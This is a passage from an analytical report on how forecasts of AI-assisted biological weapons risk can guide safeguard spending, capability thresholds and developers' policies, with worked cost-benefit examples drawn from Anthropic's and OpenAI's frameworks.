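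Counting layers of safeguards overstates the protection they give unless the layers have different weaknesses, because the people most likely to defeat one layer are often the most likely to defeat the next. If nine independent layers each stopped only 30% of attackers, just 4% would get past all nine, which is why layering is attractive. But if one attacker in ten were skilled or well-funded enough to pass every layer, and the layers stayed independent for everyone else, about 14% would get through and a tenth layer of the same kind would hardly help.

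AI could weaken several layers of safeguards at once. RAND's strategy distinguishes between AI that lowers the barriers to acquiring a weapon, AI that helps somebody bypass controls on materials, and AI that designs threats not found in nature. The 2025 scenarios were about the first. An AI that could also help people bypass controls would increase the number of capable attackers while making screening less effective. Righetti also warns that future AI could undermine defences such as DNA screening. Forecasters may therefore overestimate screening if they assume it will work as well in 2028 as it did when the rule was written.

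The 0.4% forecast also does not extend to the disasters that RAND's strategy addresses, which are at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Guerra puts confirmed COVID-19 deaths at about 7 million, so ten times that toll would be 700 times the survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths. Novel threats, which list-based screening is least likely to recognise, probably make up more of the risk at that scale.

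Some layers reduce the damage after an attack has begun. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) has separate chapters on detection, attribution and response, as well as prevention. Such measures would affect the answer to the survey's question only if they kept deaths below 100,000. If a faster response cut an epidemic's death toll from 20 million to 2 million, the forecast probability would not change. Forecasts of expected deaths, such as those in Righetti's model, would reflect most of the benefit.

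### Choosing what to do first

A government with limited money and attention cannot tell from a list of nine mitigations where to start. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) narrows the choice by considering how practical each action is and how much it might achieve. Its recommendations include filters for biological design tools, bug bounties, better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and checks on the records behind a DNA order. Such a ranking is quick to produce and can use practical knowledge that a forecaster lacks, but "high impact" may mean very different things for a filter and for disease surveillance.

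Forecasts put such measures on the same scale. The Forecasting Research Institute uses conditional forecasts of policies for this purpose, including on nuclear risk. If experts expect one measure to reduce the risk by 0.4 percentage points and another by 0.1, the second has to cost less than a quarter as much to be the better buy. The comparison can be useful even if both estimates are too high, provided they are off by about the same factor. It is much less reliable when forecasters know one measure well and the other only vaguely.

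The order can also change as measures are adopted. In the illustration above, whichever measure comes first saves 0.64 points and the next saves only 0.21. Forecasters should therefore estimate the benefit of a new safeguard given those already in place. They should estimate it again when an existing safeguard fails or a new open-weight model makes that safeguard less relevant.

Experts' expectations of a safeguard are not evidence that it works. The biosecurity experts and virologists whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected AI to double beginners' success in the laboratory, but the trial found no such effect. The trial also did not test model safeguards, because the researchers had switched off the filters. With a third group using the same models with the filters on, they could have measured how much the safeguards reduced any help the models gave, although detecting a difference would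 have required many more participants.

Tests of this kind could also improve the forecasting questions. Researchers could ask forecasters to estimate the risk if no more than two of 38 DNA providers fill a test order, rather than the risk if governments require screening. Forecasters would then all imagine the same level of protection, and repeating the test would show whether providers had reached it.

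## From a forecast to a decision on a model

Developers can use forecasts of biological risk in four ways. They can set a capability threshold in advance, at the level where the forecast risk becomes too high. They can compare the forecast for a finished model directly with a limit on risk. They can use forecasts of AI progress to decide when to start building a safeguard. They can also work out which test result would change their decision, and run that test next.

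### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability or expected size of harm. For example, a rule might bar any model from raising the yearly chance of an epidemic by more than 0.1 percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight.

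Developers can't simply copy a risk limit from another industry. Limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The Dutch nuclear limit becomes stricter with the square of the number of deaths, so for 100,000 deaths it would allow a yearly probability of one in ten trillion. The 2025 experts expected AI that could help half of non-experts make a virus to add 0.95 percentage points to that probability. This increase is about 95 billion times the Dutch limit, and no forecast of human behaviour could show that a model met a limit that low.

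Koessler and colleagues still see several advantages in stating a limit on risk. Such a limit concerns the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may guard against an ability that turns out to be harmless. The same standard can apply to biological and cyber risks, so a developer is less likely to spend heavily on a small danger and neglect a larger one. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a developer that has an expensive model to sell to decide that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable.

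Koessler and colleagues object to a strict risk limit mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Developers know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates, which are easy to defend when the inputs are so uncertain. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

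They conclude that developers should define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A developer could still have to notify its board or run more tests if a risk estimate exceeded the risk threshold, but the estimate alone would not determine the decision.

As a rough example, the median risk in the conditional forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected was 0.3%, 0.7% or 1.3% if 5%, 25% or 50% of beginners with AI completed the laboratory trial's core tasks. If risk rises in a straight line between these points and society accepts an increase of 0.1 percentage points, from 0.3% to 0.4%, the capability threshold should be about 10% of beginners. If society accepts an increase of 0.5 points, the threshold should be about 29%. Evaluators can measure the share of beginners who succeed, although a trial as small as Active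 Site's could not reliably tell 10% from 5%.

Errors in the forecasts carry over into the capability threshold, where they are harder to notice. The 2025 experts' forecasts would have justified setting the threshold at the top virology team's score, but later forecasters found that score much less alarming. Setting thresholds in advance is still better than estimating each model's risk just before release, because it gives outsiders time to dispute the numbers. But developers need to revise the thresholds when the forecasts behind them change.

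### The cost-loss rule

The cost-loss rule, a standard tool in weather forecasting, gives a way to choose how much risk to accept:

act if p > C ÷ L

Here p is the probability of the loss if nobody acts, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avoid. A fruit grower who can spend $1,000 to save a $20,000 crop from frost should do so if the chance of frost is above 5%. Below 5%, the protection costs more than it saves on average.

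In the 2025 study, safeguards cut the median forecast risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths from 1.25% to 0.4% a year. That reduction of 0.85 percentage points would avoid at least 850 expected deaths a year (0.0085 × 100,000). Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US government's disaster agency. At that value, the safeguards are worth paying for if they cost less than $7.4 billion a year.

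Suppose the safeguards cost $2 billion. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people causes a loss of $875 billion, counting only deaths, and the safeguards prevent 68% of such epidemics. The loss avoided is therefore $595 billion, and C ÷ L is 0.34%. The median expert's 1.25% is well above that, so under the rule, the safeguards are worth adopting.

Forecasters disagree too much to base the decision on the median alone. The table shows the quartiles and median of the baselines in Parry and colleagues' survey, with the 2025 experts' ratios applied to each. In each case, the dangerous ability multiplies the baseline risk by about four, and the safeguards then remove 68% of the resulting risk.

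| | Baseline risk | Risk with the ability | Expected deaths avoided a year | Value of safeguards a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.005% | 0.02% | 14 | $0.12 billion |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.25% | 850 | $7.4 billion |
| Upper quartile | 1% | 4.2% | 2,800 | $25 billion |

A lower-quartile forecaster would reject the $2 billion safeguards, and the other two would accept them. A government that gives the three views equal weight should use their average, about 1,230 expected deaths a year, rather than wait for forecasters to agree. The average is higher than the median because the highest forecast contributes most of it.

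The estimate also depends on the assumed death toll. The survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths is a minimum, while Righetti assumes that a deliberate epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. With that toll, the median expert's 0.85-point reduction in risk would avoid about 21,000 expected deaths a year, rather than 850. These figures all assume that AI already has the dangerous ability. If there is only a 10% chance of that, the 850 falls to about 85, plus any deaths the safeguards would avoid if AI lacks the ability.

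Costs are also uncertain. They include staff, computing power and legitimate research that the filters block by mistake. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its research models adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. That monitoring targets misbehaviour by the models rather than biological misuse, but it shows safeguards can be expensive. The developer pays these costs, while most of the loss from an epidemic would fall on other people. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore do too little even if it applied the rule correctly. This is one reason Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits.

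### When to start building a safeguard

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the median forecast is that a dangerous capability will arrive in five years. If the developer waits three and a half years to start, the safeguard has an even chance of being late, because the capability is as likely to arrive before the median date as after it. The developer needs to know the chance that the capability arrives within 18 months, because that is the chance that the safeguard will be late even if work starts today.

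One forecaster might think that the capability is equally likely to arrive in any month, as long as it has not arrived already. With a median of five years, the chance that it arrives within t years is

1 − 0.5^(t ÷ 5)

For 18 months, t is 1.5 and the chance is 19%. Another forecaster with the same median might be confident that the capability will take between four and six years, and so put the chance within 18 months near zero. The developer should start now if it believes the first forecaster, but can wait if it believes the second.

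The developer can estimate the cost of waiting. If the first forecaster is right and the developer starts work on the safeguard six months from now, the chance that it is late rises from 19% to 24%. In most of those cases, the model's release is delayed by six more months. Averaged over all possible arrival dates, the extra delay is about 1.3 months. If holding back a finished model costs $100 million a month, the developer should start now unless waiting would save more than $130 million.

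The median VCT forecast was at least five years too late, which shows why the early tail of a forecast matters. An 18-month project started when the survey ran would still have finished too late, but a developer that acted on a 10% or 20% chance of early arrival would have finished in 2026 instead of the 2030s.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to start work on safeguards when a system "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. This is better than waiting for the decision. However, if "likely" means more than 50%, the company would start too late on a safeguard that takes 18 months, since a much smaller chance can justify starting.

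### Which test to run next

A test can improve a decision only if some plausible result would change the decision. Another virology exam would probably not help much, because models already score far above individual experts and forecasters already know that. A repeat of the laboratory trial could help, because the panel's forecast of outbreak risk more than doubles if 25% of AI users succeed instead of 5%.

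A rough calculation shows what the trial might be worth. If 25% succeed, the safeguards would remove about 0.36 percentage points of risk, or 360 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth about $3.1 billion. At a cost of $2 billion, their net benefit would be about $1.1 billion. If 5% succeed again, AI adds little risk and the safeguards are not worth buying yet. Even a 1% chance of the higher result makes the information worth about $11 million, several times the $1.9 million that the last trial cost.

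This calculation treats the trial's result as the true success rate, but a small trial gives a noisy estimate. It also leaves out the year or more that a trial takes, during which the models improve. A developer can partly get around the delay by using cheap tests to decide when an expensive one is worthwhile. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that its policy covers, and uses studies such as laboratory trials when it needs more evidence. If forecasts suggest that a model may become dangerous before its release, the company also chooses a point during development at which to examine it.

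### What counts as severe harm

OpenAI's policy aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti argues that his scenario, in which AI helps people with both laboratory work and planning, meets this definition. In his staged model, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million a life, the 12,000 additional deaths amount to about $105 billion a year, which he rounds to $100 billion.

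The dollar comparison is doubtful because $100 billion is less than "hundreds of billions" and measures the value of lives lost rather than economic damage. The deaths are a better match, since 12,000 is in the thousands. The medians from the six experts who reviewed his model imply only 2,000 more expected deaths a year, which barely meets the definition.

A more basic difficulty is that the 12,000 is an average over many possible years. In almost all of them nobody dies in such an attack, but in a few, millions do. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention a year or an average. The same policy requires that the severe harms it tracks be felt as soon as they occur or be impossible to remedy, which suggests the company had actual events in mind.

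If the definition of severe harm concerns events, every epidemic in Righetti's model meets it, because the model only includes epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people. They would meet it even if AI had no effect on their probability, or if that probability were one in a billion. His conclusion is therefore right, but the definition doesn't take into account the most important part of his work, the rise in probability from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and the policy sets no numerical threshold for that rise.

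The definition dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still applies that version of the policy, although the company had said two weeks earlier that it would revise the policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from "a single incident". It does not specify how probable the event must be, only that the risk must be "foreseeable and material".

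### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that one developer adds when others already offer similar models. Koessler and colleagues think that limits on dangers that exist without AI, such as biological attacks, should usually apply to the increase in risk, not the total. Otherwise a developer could breach the limit because of attacks that have nothing to do with its model. But they point out that the increase depends on the baseline, which could be a world without AI, with today's models, or with the models that competitors will soon release.

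Suppose five companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and that adding safeguards at all five would cut the yearly risk by 0.64 percentage points, as in the earlier illustration of model safeguards. This would prevent at least 640 expected deaths a year, a benefit worth $5.6 billion. If each company's safeguards cost $400 million, the total of $2 billion is clearly worth paying. But if only one company adds safeguards, attackers can use the other four models and the risk hardly changes. Each company's own marginal risk is therefore close to zero, so none of them would add safeguards under the cost-loss rule.

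Measuring against a fixed date avoids part of this problem. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, so a rival's later release does not affect whether the model crosses the threshold. That release can still affect which safeguards OpenAI requires. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, as long as it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) described the policy as allowing OpenAI to release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

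These conditions prevent OpenAI from dropping its safeguards entirely while the rival still has some. But each of the five companies in the example could show that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. If every company kept its safeguards just above the weakest competitor's, the least careful company would in effect set the standard for the industry. A regulator could avoid this by applying the same requirement to all of them.

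Low marginal risk is sometimes a good reason for a company to do less to safeguard its own model. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the company might do more good by spending money on DNA screening than on its own filters. This argument is weaker before such a model exists, because the company's own release could help create the situation it later cites as an excuse.

### When nobody can rule out the danger

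Some developers act without estimating a probability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened security before it had a final answer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. Less than a month after the announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the cyber threshold.

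One correct call does not show that precaution is usually right. Evaluators can almost never rule out a danger completely, so a strict precautionary rule would require every safeguard for every capable model. Precaution also can't show which of two dangers deserves more money. Forecasts can, but those in this field differ by a factor of 200.

The cost of the safeguard determines how much this disagreement matters. In the example above, the $2 billion safeguards were worthwhile only if the risk exceeded 0.34% a year. An equally effective safeguard costing $50 million would be worthwhile above about 0.008%. Even the lower-quartile forecaster, who puts the risk at 0.02% once AI has the dangerous ability, should buy it. For cheap safeguards, "we cannot rule it out" is often reason enough, and a more exact forecast would not change the decision.

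OpenAI's policy requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the critical threshold for biology, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Halting could mean enormous losses of revenue and useful research, so for this decision it matters whether the risk is 0.02% or 4%. A temporary pause would sacrifice less than a permanent one and give evaluators time to find out more. Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, which justifies a larger margin of safety.

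### Warning levels and triggers

High thresholds make it easy to conclude that a model is still safe. Evaluators need evidence about every stage of the work to show that a model has crossed a threshold for creating new biological weapons, but they can show that it hasn't by pointing to one stage where it might fail. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Mythos 5 model fell short of such a threshold, but added protections against that danger as a precaution, though no rule required it to.

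One proposal is to keep the highest thresholds and add warning levels below them. Each level would depend on a single measurable obstacle, such as how long novices take to finish a laboratory task with AI, or how often a human has to correct the model. The developer would commit in advance to a response at each level. Partial evidence would then lead to some action, whereas today a developer can acknowledge it and change nothing.

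Forecasts could help the developer decide where to set the levels. In the example from Parry and colleagues' survey, the first level might be 10% of beginners completing the core tasks, where the forecast risk has risen by 0.1 percentage points. The next might be 29%, where it has risen by 0.5 percentage points. The developer could test a new model's safeguards more thoroughly at the first level and restrict access at the second.

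In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) says governments and companies should agree on observable triggers and pair each with a specific action. He gives an example from 2023, when bird flu killed a girl in a Cambodian village and infected her father. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained transmission between people would signal an emergency. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise in cases, and advised waiting.

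For AI, Panjabi is watching for three things:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement. Detecting this requires independent testing of models before release.
- Someone orders a dangerous DNA sequence that AI designed, or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for ways to mark and trace the output of biological design tools.
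- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. The response is wider screening by companies that make DNA, by laboratories that people can operate remotely, and of machines that make DNA on a laboratory bench.

These triggers are closer to real harm than an exam score is, but they are less precise than the one in Cambodia. "Substantially" could mean 10% of beginners or 50%, and people who disagree about the risk today would probably disagree about whether AI had reached that point. Most of the actions paired with these triggers would also have to happen before the trigger is met. For example, nobody will notice an AI-designed sequence in an order unless a tracing system already exists.

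## How far AI developers use forecasts

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 without proof that a model was dangerous. Anthropic acted because it could not rule out the danger. OpenAI publicly predicted that its upcoming models would reach its High threshold, and applied the matching safeguards the next month. Neither approach requires estimating the chance of an epidemic.

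Anthropic published rough odds for one kind of biological catastrophe in its August 2026 Risk Report, part of a series it has committed to publish every three to six months. No rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), so Anthropic's reasoning is the easiest to examine.

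The table covers two versions of Anthropic's policy and two Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is version 2.1, whose rules led to the safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026. The odds in the last row come from blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August Risk Report.

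| | Probability of harm | Forecast of reaching the next threshold | Outside forecasts | Role of forecasts in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 2.1 (March 2025) | "Acceptable levels", in words | Informal forecast of test results at the next round | Input from unnamed "expert forecasters" on which dangers to cover | Failure to rule out danger triggered the safeguards |
| Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | None | None | None | No forecast required |
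| Risk Report, February 2026 (known weapons) | "Very low but not negligible" | Plans for monitoring | Righetti's model, without his figures | Comparison with Opus 4 decided the safeguards |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade for novel weapons | Misalignment section covers present models only | Active Site's trial, which is a measurement | Discovery of a gap in the filters changed a rating |

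OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also sets no numerical limit on the probability of harm, and the forecast that triggers its work on safeguards has no date.

### From a safety buffer to a Risk Report

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, relied on an implicit forecast. Evaluators had to design tests that would trigger while a model was still a sixfold scale-up in training away from the threshold, which required predicting what that scale-up would do. In October 2024, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It had used "rough predictions" instead, and it warned that "quantitative predictions may become necessary".

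The next version dropped the sixfold figure. By version 2.1, Anthropic had to "make informal forecasts" at each full round of testing of how much the model's scores would rise before the next round, given more training and better ways of getting results out of it. A new round was due after six months of such improvements, or sooner if effective compute (a measure of both computing power and better algorithms) had grown fourfold.

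Such a forecast guards against clearing a model that becomes dangerous six months later because users have learned to get more out of it. It is also easy to check against the next round of tests. But it predicts test scores, which are many steps away from harm. Anthropic said in a footnote that it hoped to improve these forecasts until it could rely on them "for risk judgments".

That did not happen before Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported Active Site's laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous and arrived after stronger models were available. Such uncertain evidence was also a weak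 basis for asking rivals or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly anyway, and Anthropic doubted that it could reach the highest levels of security alone, since RAND had judged the top level "currently not possible".

When the evidence can't settle a question, forecasters normally give a probability. Anthropic chose written argument instead. On its update page, it says the new Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy doesn't require a number. Under version 3.4, the company must discuss the risk that remains after its safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The informal forecasts of version 2.1 are gone. This is an odd time to drop them, because judging overall risk takes more forecasting than checking a model against a threshold.

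Some of the new commitments still depend on predictions. Anthropic promises to delay a model that can automate AI research if the company has "clear evidence" that no competitor "will soon develop" one. Outsiders can't tell what probability would make the evidence "clear" or how long a period "soon" covers.

### A threshold that moved

Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and if the potential damage was far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the threshold has included damage on the scale of COVID-19, and a model has had to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could do without one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise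 need to recruit. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023.

The new wording is stricter about damage and looser about help, and the second change matters more for current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the February wording, that would have come close to crossing the threshold.

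Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat better, which may be true. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries that the threshold now excludes other ways a model could help. He also expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Attaching a forecast to the threshold would make such changes easier to judge. If Anthropic had published its risk estimates for both "significantly help" and "functionally substitute", outsiders could see whether it had corrected a definition or accepted more danger.

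The wording of this threshold matters less than it might seem, though, because when a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and send policymakers recommendations about the most worrying threats. Anthropic recommends the demanding measures, such as security against well-resourced thieves, for the whole industry, but does not promise to adopt them if other developers don't.

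### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the stricter of the two sets it had defined in detail. These safeguards include filters that block dangerous biological content and tighter protection of the model's weights. Anthropic called this "a precautionary decision", made because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons.

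The evidence included a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Anthropic gives the results in its February 2026 Risk Report:

| | Average mark | Multiple of the internet group's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
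| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |
| Threshold for ASL-3 safeguards | 70% | 2.8 |

Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, but its margin of error runs from 50% to 76%, or 2.0 to 3.0 times the internet group's score, so the threshold lies within it. Sonnet 4's margin reaches only 2.1 times that score, and Anthropic released that model with the lighter safeguards. Both margins would be wider if they included the uncertainty in the internet group's score.

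Other evidence was just as inconclusive. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would stop many people from succeeding.

Version 2.1 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The decision was therefore based on Anthropic's failure to rule out danger. Scores had been rising from model to model, which made the danger harder to dismiss, but the rule would have required the same decision without that trend.

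This did not involve a probability of harm. The 2.8 is a ratio of scores for a written plan, and a plan that scores 2.8 times as high doesn't make an epidemic 2.8 times as likely. The laboratory trial later showed that success on paper can carry over only slightly into practice.

Estimating the probability of harm would likely not have changed the outcome either. Anthropic later reported that it could run the safeguards at reasonable cost, and cheap safeguards are worth having even when the risk is low.

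Anthropic has since given the same safeguards to models with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4. As of February 2026, it reserved the expensive trials for weaker models that might need only lighter safeguards. This policy is sensible for choosing between two sets of safeguards, because a trial of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 could not have changed the choice, but it gives little information about how much the risk has grown. The February report lists Opus 4's trial result for Opus 4.6. Anthropic still runs the VCT on newer models, and Opus 4.6 scored 48%, but the company reports the score only to show the trend, because all its models beat the human experts.

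### OpenAI's prediction, June 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI said publicly that it expected its upcoming models to reach its High level in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Nobody could yet test the unfinished models, so the prediction had to rest on a trend, and it covered the models' abilities rather than the chance of an epidemic.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with High-level safeguards the following month. By then it was acting as a precaution, as Anthropic had.

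This makes the June forecast hard to score. If "reach High" means that OpenAI treats a model as High, the forecast came true within weeks. If it means that a model can help a novice cause severe harm, Active Site's trial, which used leading models from the same summer, is evidence against the forecast. OpenAI both made the forecast and classified the model, so under the first meaning it decided whether its own forecast came true.

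Since OpenAI had its safeguards ready in July, it must have begun work on them before the June announcement. The forecast was useful mainly as notice to people outside the company. They could have planned better with a date and a probability, because "coming models" might arrive next month or next year. A government needs far longer than that to pass a law on DNA screening.

### Odds on a novel weapon, August 2026

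In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic treats known and novel weapons separately. For known weapons, it worries mainly about people with few resources, because it believes a well-resourced group could already succeed without AI. Mowshowitz replies that it still matters if AI makes the work much easier for a group that could have succeeded without it.

For novel weapons, Anthropic considers well-resourced groups too. It expects the damage to be at least ten times that of COVID-19, though it finds human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. It argues that such a catastrophe is highly unlikely because someone would have to attempt the weapon, succeed in making it, and then use it or let it escape. Mowshowitz reports the estimates for each stage:

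| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor makes the attempt | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| The weapon is used or escapes within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| Product of the three | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Overall range reported, per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The overall range is exactly ten times the product, which could reflect ten separate actors or a yearly chance added up over ten years. Which explanation is correct matters when updating the estimate, because AI could increase both the number of capable actors and each one's chance of success.

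Multiplying all the low figures and then all the high ones also exaggerates the uncertainty, because the true values are unlikely to lie at the same extreme in all three stages. If the stages are independent and roughly lognormal, and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the combined 90% range is about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 170 per decade. The top of this range is 34 times the bottom, compared with 400 times for the reported range. The combined range would be wider if the estimates for the three stages tended to be too high or too low together.

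Mowshowitz thinks the inputs look low, especially the chance that a finished weapon escapes by accident. The first-stage estimate, a 1% to 10% chance that a given actor makes an attempt, also seems low unless it covers only weapons far worse than those that states are already thought to pursue. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence community assessment that several states likely maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

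Mowshowitz also asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much help the AI gives. It should if the figures are to guide a decision about a model, because the developer needs the odds both with and without that model. A single range for the whole event combines risks that the model creates with risks that would exist anyway.

Even so, the range is narrow enough for some decisions. Ten times the confirmed deaths from COVID-19 is about 70 million. An event of that size would mean 140,000 expected deaths a year if its probability were 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year, and 350 if it were 1 in 20,000 per decade. At Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, the expected yearly loss is between $3 billion and $1.2 trillion. Safeguards that cost $2 billion a year would have to remove about two-thirds of the risk to be worth buying at the low end, but less than 0.2% of it at the high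 end. They are therefore likely to be worth buying for anyone who gives the high end even a small weight.

### What a rating in words conceals

Anthropic describes the biological risk as low but not negligible. In February it had rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", but in August it decided that "low" would have been right in February too, because its safeguards had a failure it hadn't known about at the time.

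Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were not running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. By February, Anthropic had deliberately exempted up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company and a few hundred others, as well as government users with security clearances. The accidental gap affected about five times as many people as the deliberate exemptions outside government.

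Anthropic then had a Claude model search every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk.

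Righetti's staged model allows a rough check on that conclusion. He assumed that, with AI's help available, there would be 0.06 attempts a year per million science graduates and 0.3 per million biology PhDs. At those rates, 50,000 people would be expected to make between 0.003 and 0.014 attempts in eleven months, so the chance that even one of them tried is at most about 1.4%. The calculation assumes that the contractors were no more dangerous than other people with similar training. Anthropic undermines that assumption by conceding in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

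Anthropic concluded more broadly that there is an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Any forecast of what safeguards achieve should account for such issues. A developer might measure that its filters block 99% of dangerous requests, but that figure doesn't cover traffic that never reaches the filters. Readers can't tell from the change from "very low" to "low" how much allowance Anthropic made for unknown issues. The company might have doubled its estimate of the risk or multiplied it by ten.

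### Why developers hesitate to publish numbers

In the February report, Anthropic says it is uncertain about biological risk because it does not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and it has to test its models on substitutes for the dangerous tasks. It says its staff "do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" for the risk from automated research.

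Anthropic removes some details from its reports for public safety, so it might have to publish a probability without the inputs others would need to check it. Righetti had the same problem with his estimate of whether a release becomes an epidemic. Readers could also trust a rough guess too much because it comes from the company that built the model, particularly once newspapers quote only the middle of the range.

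These are good reasons to publish a wide range, but weaker reasons to publish only a label such as "low", because the label is just as uncertain and doesn't show readers how large the uncertainty is. Mowshowitz complains that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium" risk, so the final rating is partly a matter of impression. The August odds show that a company can publish a range whose ends differ by a factor of 400 without claiming to be precise.

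In February, Anthropic cited Righetti's study to support its statement that AI "could materially increase the likelihood" of attacks, but did not repeat his numbers. His median estimate for the yearly chance of an epidemic was roughly 1% with capable AI and no new safeguards. Anthropic's description of the risk as "very low" takes its safeguards into account, so it is compatible with his estimate. But "very low" could mean that the safeguards reduce his 1% to 0.2% or to 0.002%, and these would justify very different spending on further protection.

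The lack of a number also limits outside reviewers, who can show that an argument has gaps but not how far the conclusion should move. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which also rated the risk very low, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. In August, Anthropic rated the same risk as low, with less confidence than before.

### Forecasting one's own risk

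A developer has an incentive to produce low estimates of its own model's danger. Koessler and colleagues raised this problem about risk limits, but it applies equally to a rating in words, which is easier to adjust and harder to prove wrong. Anthropic argues in the August report that the benefits of its work justify the risks, but Mowshowitz replies that the company obviously cannot be objective about that.

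Anthropic's rules only partly address the conflict. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide what follows from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, see the report afterward. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. This exception is sensible because that argument is the most likely to excuse whatever the company already wants to do.

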